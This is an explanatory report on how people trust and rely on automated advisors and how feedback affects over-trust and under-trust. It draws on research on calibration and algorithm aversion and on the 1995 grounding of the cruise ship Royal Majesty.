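# Trust in automated advisors and whether feedback corrects over-trust

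## Trust, reliance and calibration

An automated advisor is a system that recommends an answer or an action to a person who makes the final decision. Examples include a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and a chatbot asked which of two answers is correct. Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in machines since the 1970s, first in places such as factories and cockpits and more recently with artificial intelligence. They have repeatedly found that people accept wrong output they could have caught, and that people also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good output, often after seeing the machine fail.

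Showing people how often an advisor was right seems a natural way to correct misplaced trust, and it could work in two ways. The feedback might change how much a person relies on the advisor overall, or it might change how well the person can tell the advisor's good answers from its bad ones. A person can improve in one of these respects without improving in the other, as some simple arithmetic will show.

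### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brought together research on trust between people and research on trust in machines. Its widely used definition describes trust as the attitude that an advisor will help a person reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, which with an advisor means following or overriding the recommendation. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow.

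Trust and reliance often do not match. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. When a car navigation aid made errors, trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, who were less sure of their own way. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) states that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

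The measured link between trust and reliance is weak. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with AI help, reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated trust in the system and their tendency to follow it, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even that figure is doubtful, because the correlations within the three groups that the paper lists separately were negative. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which the paper attributes partly to the social barriers to asking a person. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately. A participant who reports less trust in the machine at the end of an experiment may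 still follow it as much as before.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite problems in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a machine properly or biases their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of a machine that could have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs on one shift in a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of the healthy shifts. Over a thousand shifts, operators will hear about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Operators who start to ignore such an alarm are acting reasonably, because its designers set the sensitivity without considering how rare the fault was. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a task without regard for its effect on human performance.

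Misuse and disuse are behaviors. The matching attitudes are over-trust, which means expecting more of an advisor than its performance warrants, and under-trust, which means expecting less. Research on advice also uses two narrower terms. Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms the alternative, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

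### When trust is appropriate

Lee and See use several measures to judge how well a person's trust fits what a machine can do. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who gives a trust rating of 7 out of 10 to an advisor that is right 95% of the time, and 6 out of 10 to one that is right 55% of the time, has poor resolution, because the ratings barely reflect the large difference in accuracy.

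Specificity describes what a person's trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts some functions of a machine and doubts others, as a driver might trust a navigation aid for distances but not for road closures. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with the machine's capability from moment to moment, so the same driver trusts the aid less in the week after a new bridge opens. People make some of these distinctions unprompted. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones.

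Lee and See describe three routes by which people come to trust a machine. On the analytic route, a person reasons from evidence, using experience to estimate how likely the machine is to perform. This takes effort, and Lee and See doubt that people do much of it. On the analogical route, a person trusts the machine as they would trust others in its category, or relies on rules and reputation. Hearsay alone can create this kind of trust. False alarms normally slow people's responses to later warnings, but in one experiment a rumour that overstated the alarms' accuracy cancelled this effect. On the affective route, trust follows feelings, especially the feeling that an expectation has been confirmed or betrayed.

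Lee and See hold that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. Part of their evidence comes from gambling tasks, in which healthy players began to avoid risky choices before they could say that those choices were risky. Gambling differs from reading a machine's recommendation, so applying the claim to automated advice is more a plausible extrapolation than a measured result. If it is right, a table of error rates will do little to change how much somebody trusts a machine when that trust rests on reputation or a frightening experience.

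A person's mental model of an advisor is their set of beliefs about what it can do, how it works and when it fails. People base their expectations on this model before they see any evidence, and it affects which errors they notice afterwards. New users often have to build the model from a description of what the machine is for, with no record of how it has performed. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, operators who read a statement of an automatic system's purpose began with high faith in it. Some people go further and start with the belief that machines perform almost without error, which researchers call the perfect automation schema.

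Trust and reliance reinforce each other. People use a machine they trust, and seeing it work usually builds more trust. They also check a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults that they never see. Conversely, an operator who switches off an automatic pump controller can no longer watch it perform, which Lee and See suggest is one reason trust does not fully recover after the controller improves. An advisor's recommendation, by contrast, stays on the screen even when the person rejects it, so the person can keep learning about the advisor if somebody eventually reveals the correct answer.

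Trust also takes time to adjust. In the data Lee and See describe, a fault affected trust most strongly right away, and the effect then faded exponentially. Equations of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

### Ann and Ben

Calibration describes a person's view of the advisor as a whole, so a well-calibrated person may still disagree at the wrong moments. In this report, selectivity is the skill of following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

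Suppose an advisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ann overrides 18 of its answers, 10 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. Ben also overrides 18 but picks them at random, so on average he overrides 3.6 wrong answers and 14.4 right ones.

| | Ann | Ben (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers overridden | 18 | 18 |
| Follow rate | 82% | 82% |
| Right answers followed, of 80 | 72 | 65.6 |
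| Wrong answers overridden, of 20 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 82 | 69.2 |

An observer who recorded only the follow rates could not tell these two people apart, and might well congratulate both, since 82% sits close to the advisor's true accuracy. Yet Ann does slightly better than the advisor alone and Ben does much worse. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule for somebody in Ben's position. If the advisor is right with probability *p* and a person follows it at rate *f* without being able to tell right answers from wrong, the expected share of correct decisions is

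*fp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.82, this comes to 0.692. If the advisor is right more than half the time, such a person can never expect to outscore it, and each extra override lowers their expected score. At 80% accuracy, each override loses Ben 0.6 of a correct decision on average. Ben might begin by following every answer and score 80 out of 100. If he then overrides 18 answers after being truthfully warned that the advisor makes mistakes, he no longer over-trusts it, but he can expect to make about eleven fewer correct decisions.

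The follow rate alone is a poor guide to a person's score. Someone who overrides 18 of these 100 answers could score anywhere from 62, if every override falls on a right answer, to 98, if every override falls on a wrong one. A simple measure of selectivity, close to one proposed in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), divides the rate at which a person follows right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Ann follows 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8. Ben's ratio is 1, which indicates no selectivity.

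Each person's shortfall from a perfect score also has two parts. Ann is 18 points short. She lost 2 points because she overrode 18 answers when she should have overridden 20, and 16 because some of those she overrode were the wrong ones. Ben lost 2 points for the first reason and 28.8 for the second. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide losses in a similar way, but measure them against the score that an ideally rational person could have reached with the same information. They call the loss from following advice too much or too little "reliance loss" and the loss from following it in the wrong cases "discrimination loss".

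They then reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had given people AI help with questions from the American law-school admission test. The participants did over-rely on the AI, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss, which would have remained even if their overall level of reliance had been exactly right.

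A recent experiment put people in a position similar to Ben's. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right about three cars in four. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written reasons for each. People who saw the separate verdicts followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% in the other group. But they also followed more of the wrong advice, overriding only 35.4% of it, compared with 43.8%. In both groups, people followed right advice at about 1.2 times the rate they followed wrong advice.

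Decisions still improved, from 61.8% correct to 66.9%, because most of the advice was right and people followed more of it. Measured by accuracy alone, the fuller display would have seemed to improve people's judgement. Across all four groups in the experiment, participants overrode 30.5% of the advice and got 63.9% of the cars right. Overriding at random at the same rate would have given about 60%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to override. Never overriding would have given 75%.

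### Kinds of feedback

"Feedback" covers several different things a person might learn about an advisor, some of which are far more informative about individual cases than others. This may help explain why attempts to improve reliance have had such mixed results. In their review, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect.

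Outcome feedback gives the person the correct answer after each decision. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a question with a chatbot, gave a final answer, and then learned whether it was correct, repeating this five times. This feedback can in principle teach people to be selective, because they see which cases went wrong and can look for what those cases share. It can just as easily teach only a general level of trust, which is sometimes enough. Some of the chatbots in this experiment argued for the wrong answer every time. When *p* = 0 in the formula above, each extra override is a gain, so the best policy is to distrust all the advice, which requires no skill at telling cases apart. Success with an advisor that is always wrong is therefore weak evidence of how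 well people would do with one that is wrong a fifth of the time.

A cumulative track record, such as "right in 80 of the last 100 cases", bears directly on calibration. It can also help with selectivity, even though the number is the same for every case, because people who are sure of some answers and unsure of others can compare their own confidence with the advisor's record and follow the advisor where they would otherwise be guessing. This may have happened in an experiment by Lai and Tan, who asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found less discrimination loss among participants who knew the AI's accuracy than among those who saw a heatmap explaining its verdict. The benefit depends on people having some knowledge of their own to compare, which Ben lacks.

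A general warning, such as a note under a chatbot's reply that it can make mistakes, provides even less information. It indicates that users should trust the chatbot less, but not how much less or in which cases.

Users who are told why an advisor errs learn the conditions under which it fails. Suppose that Ben's advisor judges photographs, and that blurred ones account for 15 of its 20 wrong answers and only 5 of its 80 right ones. Once Ben knows this, he can override the advisor on the 20 blurred photographs and follow it on the rest. He would then score 90, whereas 20 random overrides would give him 68 on average. Similarly, Lee and See report that operators' trust in a faulty machine falls until they understand the fault and learn to work around it, and that people will rely on a faulty system if they know about the fault beforehand. The reasons that many AI systems print beside an answer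 are a different type of explanation. In the used-car experiment, the written reasons were arguments for the model's verdict on each car, including the cars it had got wrong.

Trainers can go beyond describing failures and make the system fail on purpose, so that people experience a failure, and perhaps miss it, before anything depends on their noticing. Being caught out may also influence trust through the affective route, which a written account of the same fault might not. Trainees may learn only the failures they rehearsed. Lee and See describe a related flight simulator experiment in which participants watched an automated engine display while steering and managing fuel. Those who took over the engine monitoring themselves for ten minutes were substantially better afterwards at detecting the automation's failures.

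## The grounding of the Royal Majesty and how a frame hides errors

In June 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed silently, and the ship's officers, who had never practised for such a failure, sailed on for more than 33 hours without noticing. The ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where they thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

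The system steered the ship, but its map display also acted as an automated advisor on the ship's position, and the officers had to decide whether to believe it.

### A lost signal

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. Fifty-two minutes out, the receiver's antenna cable began to separate. The receiver then switched automatically to dead reckoning, which calculates a position from the last known one using only speed and heading, so it ignores sideways drift. An east-northeasterly wind was blowing, and the ship drifted west by about half a mile for each hour of the voyage.

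The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirping and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The map on the main console looked the same as before, with the ship on its planned track.

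Two safeguards should have exposed the error. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions matched and the alarm stayed silent. The master (the ship's captain) also had the officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the map. The screen they read the coordinates from showed "DR", but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

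The ship carried a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land, independently of GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. By then the actual difference was probably well over ten miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

### The evening of 10 June

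At about 18:45 the chief officer was expecting to pass the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. A radar target appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected, where the map showed the buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it as the ship passed. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west, that marks a wreck. When the master telephoned to ask, the chief officer said the ship had passed the entrance buoy, but did not mention that he hadn't seen it.

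The second officer took over at 20:00 and shortened the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. About half an hour later the lookouts reported a yellow light to port, and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, and ships in the lanes are normally too far away to see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never found the next buoy on the route, either by eye or on radar, but told the master that he had seen it. He testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer again did nothing, and the ship sailed through it.

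At about 22:20 the ship swerved. The second officer switched to manual steering, and the master ran to the bridge, turned on the other radar at its 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The crew compared the GPS with the Loran-C only after the grounding, and the master realised that the GPS position was off by at least 15 miles.

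### Fitting evidence into a frame

A frame is a person's current explanation of a situation, and it determines what they look for and how they interpret new evidence. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, proposed that people trying to understand events always start from some frame, however minimal. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, develop this into the data/frame model. They define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame while also fitting a frame around the data. The frame helps people separate signal from noise. One or two early facts usually serve as anchors, which influence the choice of frame and therefore what the person looks for next.

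The model has six activities, and the officers' conduct can be sorted under them.

| Activity | What a person does | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborating the frame | Adds details that fit | The chief officer took the radar target for the entrance buoy |
| Preserving the frame | Explains away what does not fit | The second officer supposed that the radar had missed the next buoy |
| Questioning the frame | Asks whether the explanation is wrong | The master asked about both buoys, and accepted the answers |
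| Comparing frames | Weighs rival explanations | Nobody properly compared the GPS and Loran-C positions before the grounding |
| Seeking a frame | Looks for an explanation when the old one no longer works | The master turned on the other radar and went to check the chart |
| Reframing | Adopts a new explanation | The master concluded, after the grounding, that the GPS was wrong |

Sieck and colleagues call an argument that explains away awkward data a "knowledge shield", and the habit of doing so "bending the map". They drew partly on 14 accounts from their own research staff of getting lost while driving. The second officer's remark about the radar is a good example of a knowledge shield, although he made it at a hearing, to account for a false report. There is no record of what he thought about the red lights or the white water. He may have explained them away, or never treated them as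 information about the ship's position.

A frame of over-trust did harm here by reducing checks and by making misleading evidence look like confirmation. An officer who is sure of the map has little reason to consult the Loran-C or widen the radar's range. The chief officer took the wreck buoy as one more sign that the ship was on course, and he testified that the GPS and map displays had made it unnecessary to confirm which buoy it was.

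How much an observation should count depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. The hourly plots would have shown the ship on its track whether or not it was there, so even thirty of them were no evidence of its position. The radar target was better evidence because a buoy seldom turns up by chance where somebody expects a different one, although the NTSB thought that was probably what happened here. The chief officer's inference from the target was reasonable as far as it went, but he should have checked it further.

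Preserving a frame is often reasonable too, because radars do miss buoys. Suppose the second officer began with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the GPS position was badly wrong, and that a missing buoy is 20 times as likely when a ship is off course as when it is on course. The odds then rise to 1 to 500, and he would still be right to think the GPS was probably working. If the red lights are 50 times as likely off course, the odds become 1 to 10. White water that is 20 times as likely off course brings them to 2 to 1 in favour of an error. These figures are invented and assume that the signs are independent, but they show how explaining away each sign can hide an error. An officer who does so and returns to his original odds each time never gets beyond 1 to 200, however many such signs he sees. Even at 1 to 500, a glance at the Loran-C would have been worthwhile with 1,509 people on board.

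### Display, training and procedure

Besides over-trust, the NTSB blamed the cruise line's inadequate training, the design of the bridge system, the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw.

The case against the design is strong. The installer had not connected the GPS receiver to an external alarm, and the NTSB judged that a loud, continuous one would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. The autopilot accepted one position source at a time and could not compare the GPS with the Loran-C. The NTSB thought the ship would probably not have grounded if the builders had properly adapted the automation to its users. Somebody had also mistakenly left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero instead of three metres. At the usual setting, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

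The officers' frame also included a picture of GPS failure that came from earlier failures and did not match this one. Interference had often disturbed the GPS signal for a few minutes, and when it did, the map jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. The officers came to rely on the alarm to reveal a bad position, although the primary indicator was the letters on the receiver. They had seen "SOL" and "DR" come and go many times during these brief episodes, and the NTSB suggests that they had perhaps learned to give the letters little attention.

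The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and had only three weeks of on-the-job training, which probably gave him very little experience of malfunctions. The cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's courses, and nobody tested what new officers had learned. Company rules required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how to make it. Better training might well have taught the officers that the autopilot's alarm could not detect when the receiver was in dead reckoning. But they already knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, so ignorance cannot explain why they missed those symbols.

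Sieck and colleagues studied what experience adds by giving six expert and six novice army specialists a series of situation reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia, and asking them to interpret each one as it arrived. Both groups reasoned in much the same way, but the experts questioned the quality of the data more often, while the novices tended to take reports at face value and were more likely to dismiss important signals as noise. Sieck and colleagues inferred that the experts' advantage came from richer mental models, and that teaching novices to "think like experts" would achieve little. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, but if the finding holds, a bridge officer would gain more from learning how a particular receiver fails than from general advice to be sceptical.

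Design, training and past experience explain why the officers trusted the map and why no alarm made them doubt it, but they are a weaker explanation for what happened after 20:00. An officer looking outside the ship needed no knowledge of electronics to see that the red lights, the missing buoy and the white water did not fit the planned route. Over-trust in the map better explains what happened then. The NTSB wrote that the officers were "sailing the map display instead of using navigation aids or lookout information".

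The master had much better reason to trust the map than the second officer did. He had asked for independent evidence, and his officers reported two buoys, although they had misidentified one and no one had seen the other. But like the second officer, he never compared the GPS with the Loran-C. The second officer's false answer was a failure of honesty as well as attention, and theories of sensemaking do little to explain why he gave it.

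A single accident cannot show how much each cause contributed. Nobody measured the officers' trust, and no other crew sailed the same voyage with a better display. The NTSB wrote only that the officers "may have believed" that years of reliable GPS had made a second source unnecessary. Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where the second officer thought his ship was. The call was not urgent and came amid conversation in Portuguese. The NTSB found it reasonable that he did not respond.

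### When a person's own frame fails

The crew of the Royal Majesty got their frame from the machine and kept it until the last five minutes before the grounding. Experiments can separate a person's own frame from the machine's output and break the frame on purpose. Di Prisco and Dello Russo did this in three studies with number puzzles (*Sensemaking and AI*, 2026).

In the first study, participants completed two easy sequences of rising numbers, which led them to expect every answer to rise. After a third, more ambiguous puzzle, the experimenters told half of them that their answer was right and half that it was wrong, regardless of what they had written. On the fourth puzzle, some participants could see a suggestion from an AI tool described as 70% accurate in earlier tests. The suggestion was 4, 12, 40, 28, 36, which does not rise steadily, and it came with no reasons.

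Of the 93 people who saw the suggestion, those told they had been right mostly kept their frame. Their odds of dismissing the suggestion out of hand were 5.5 times those of people told they had been wrong. Being told they were wrong roughly tripled people's odds of accepting it. About a quarter of the 93 accepted the suggestion but couldn't explain it, even though the experimenters had warned that a correct answer without an explanation would earn only half the bonus. Three others accepted it and gave an explanation.

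The feedback changed how much participants relied on the AI, even though it was about their own reasoning and gave them no information about the AI or the quality of this particular suggestion. The suggestion was based on a valid but obscure pattern, so accepting it was not necessarily a mistake, and the study cannot show whether people became more or less selective.

In the second study, 50 students thought aloud as they worked. Those told they had been wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's answer, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Most participants still refused the suggestion, but seven of the 11 who accepted it spent all their remaining time trying to justify it and never looked for their own solution. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting": the person stops asking what the answer is and starts asking why the AI's answer is right.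 One participant recalled, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution". In the data/frame model's terms, the AI's suggestion had become the anchor for a new frame. These seven cases show that this happens, but they are too few to establish how often.

The third study measured how much bad advice harms performance. All 163 participants heard that their third answer was wrong, and some then saw a suggestion that fitted no valid pattern. In that group, 65% solved the fourth puzzle, compared with about 90% of those who saw no suggestion. Because everyone's frame had failed, the study had no comparison group with intact confidence, so it leaves open whether the earlier setback made the bad advice more harmful.

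## Camouflaged soldiers and forecasts: trust lost after visible errors

The number puzzles gave people feedback on their own reasoning. In experiments for the US Army, the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues studied what happens when people see the machine itself make mistakes. Participants expected a great deal of the machine at first, but many later turned down its help, even after learning that it was better at the task than they were.

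### The contrast detector

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a task in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for about three quarters of a second. Roughly half the slides contained a soldier in camouflage, who was obvious in some and very hard to find in others. After each slide the students said whether a soldier was there. An automated advisor, the "contrast detector", gave its own verdict by showing the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The experimenters told the students that it scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being.

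Before the slides began, the experimenters warned the students that their aid was not perfect and asked how many errors it would make in 200 slides. Students who were going to work with the detector predicted 14 on average, which would make it right 93% of the time. Others, who were going to see a previous participant's answers, predicted 46, about half the 100 errors expected from tossing a coin. Nobody had seen either aid at work, so the difference must have come from general ideas about machines and people.

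### Advice before and after the decision

In one experiment, the students saw the detector's result before they answered. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students gave the wrong answer on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues took this as evidence of over-reliance, since students erred more often by following bad advice than by ignoring good advice.

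That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because anybody who gives an advisor any weight will do worse when it is wrong. A student who followed the 90% detector on every slide would get nine in ten right, but by this measure would over-rely as badly as possible, because they would repeat all of its errors and never reject a correct verdict. A more useful comparison is with somebody who always followed the advice. The table is based on the assumption that the two error rates were the same for all three detectors. Those rates come from a statistical model of detection, not simple counts, so the results are approximate.

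| Detector's accuracy | Errors if always followed | Errors at the students' rates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 18.6% |
| 75% | 25% | 16.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.4% |

On these figures, students with the best detector overrode it too often. Students overall were fairly selective, following 87% of the right verdicts and 27% of the wrong ones. That ratio of 3.2 was higher than the roughly 1.2 in the used-car experiment, presumably because the students could see many of the soldiers for themselves.

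More worryingly, the detector's accuracy made no clear difference to how much the students relied on it, even though it ranged from barely better than chance to nearly always right and the experimenters had told them the accuracy near the start. Dzindolet and colleagues thought that giving information after every slide might have worked better.

In other experiments the students answered first, rated their confidence, and only then saw the detector's verdict. After all 200 slides, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored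 an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order of events. Students who see the aid's verdict first can rely on it instead of looking carefully, which is automation bias. If they have already answered, they can compare the verdict with their own answer, and people tend to overrate their own performance. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in what they measured. The first kind recorded answers slide by slide, while the second recorded a single choice. They were also separate studies, with no random assignment between them.

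Choosing wrongly also cost students little. A student who made 40 errors to the detector's 20 would expect one fewer correct answer in ten by relying on their own answers, a loss of 50 cents. Some students seem to have accepted that loss on principle. In one experiment, 17% of those with an automated aid and 44% of those with a human one gave moral reasons for relying on themselves. One wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". Others, 23% of participants, said they trusted the detector less than themselves, and we can learn much about trust only from their choices.

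### Errors on easy slides

A student who is not told the correct answers during the task can notice the detector's errors only by already knowing the answer, which mostly happens on easy slides. If a soldier is standing in the open and the screen reads "absent", the student can see that the detector is wrong. If the student and the detector both miss a well-hidden soldier, the student does not notice the error. When the detector finds a soldier whom the student missed, the student may mistake the correct detection for a false alarm.

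Suppose a student misjudges 40 slides and the detector misjudges 20 different ones. They will disagree on 60 slides, and the detector will be right on 40 of them. But if the student always trusted their own judgment, they would believe that the detector had made 60 errors and that they themselves had made none.

When a partner makes a mistake on an easy case, people also infer that it will do badly on harder ones. This is sensible with a human partner, since someone who misses a soldier in the open is unlikely to find one in the bushes. It is less sensible with a machine that measures contrast, because the slides that are hard for it may not be the ones that are hard for people.

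Two target-detection experiments tested this inference. Some participants had an aid that erred only on difficult trials, and others had one that erred on easy trials. Those who saw errors on easy trials trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. The effects were similar whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

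The finding extends to language models. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. They compared blatant mistakes with equally wrong ones that were harder to spot, using a predictive model in an estimation task and a language model in a reasoning task. The blatant mistakes put people off more in both tasks. An advisor's reputation may therefore depend less on how often it is wrong than on whether its users can spot its errors.

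*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured how trust changed from one trial to the next. In each of 40 trials, participants tried to pick out an image they had seen before, received a recommendation, answered again and rated their trust. Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than right ones raised it. The loss was greater when the final answer was wrong, and marginally greater when the participant's first answer had been right. A right recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. People who are already good at the task notice an advisor's failures most and benefit least from its successes, so they should lose trust in it fastest. If each failure lowered trust four times as much as each success raised it, trust in an advisor that was right 80% of the time would not rise on average.

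### Hiding the errors or explaining them

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies using the same slides. Students again first considered the detector trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one. The studies tested two ways to prevent this distrust.

The first approach was to keep telling students how much better the detector was doing than they were. Students relied on it appropriately only when they received this feedback continuously and could not see the detector's individual errors.

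Hiding the detector's errors stops people from overreacting to them, but it also prevents people from learning where the detector fails. That is acceptable when the detector is better than the person at every kind of case, as here, but it works poorly when each is better at different cases.

The second remedy was to explain why the detector might err. Students who received an explanation kept more of their trust in the detector and relied on it more, but they did so even when the detector was too poor to justify it.

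In the earlier example, knowing why his advisor failed helped Ben because he could check each photograph for blur before deciding. A student with less than a second per slide could hardly check for anything, so an explanation probably served as an excuse, making errors less surprising and easier to forgive whether the detector made few or many.

### Betting on a forecast

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a similar loss of trust among people making forecasts, in five experiments with 2,367 participants in all. In three experiments, participants read application data for real business-school students and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. In the other two, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

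Four of the experiments randomly assigned participants to make practice forecasts and learn the results, watch the model's forecasts and results, do both, or do neither. Participants then chose whether the model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The human was the participant, except in one experiment, where it was a previous participant. Participants made a single choice for all the paid forecasts before seeing any of them, so they could not use the model for some and the human for others.

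The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of practice forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Those participants were still significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

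The largest experiment, on airline passengers, shows roughly how large the effect is. The counts below come from *Reproducing the original findings*, a set of teaching notes in which a rerun of the analysis on the original data matched the published results. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| What people saw first | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
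|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% (145 of 267) | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own results | 60% (157 of 261) | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's results | 44% (111 of 253) | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% (106 of 255) | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. "Aversion" is a strong word for an effect that changed the choice of about one person in seven. Still, the change was for the worse, because the model's forecast would have earned an average of 49 cents and the participant's own forecast 30 cents.

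Watching the model made people's estimates of its perfect predictions more accurate, but their estimates of its typical error less accurate. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The true figures were about 6 and 2. People who had watched the model expected it to get about 15, which was closer to the truth but still far too high. When estimating the model's average error, people with no experience guessed 5.1 ranks, not far from the actual 4.3. Those who had watched both forecasters guessed 6.5, although the model's errors they had just seen averaged 4.4.

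Even so, they expected their own forecasts to be worse, missing by 8.3 ranks on average, and they had more confidence in the model. Yet most chose their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human. People seem to have bet on the model only when they were clearly more confident in it, and seeing it err reduced that difference in confidence. A preference for relying on oneself, like that of the students with the coupons, may explain part of this but cannot explain all of it, because seeing the model err also made it less appealing when the alternative was a stranger.

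### People who preferred the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what sounds like the opposite result. In most of their experiments people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. Logg and colleagues measured the weight each person gave the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight on advice runs from 0, when a person ignores the advice, to 1, when they adopt it completely. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, "163 pounds", which was one pound too low. Some were told that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move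 to 152 for the algorithm and 149 for other people.

People showed the same preference when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgement and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected people to prefer human advice.

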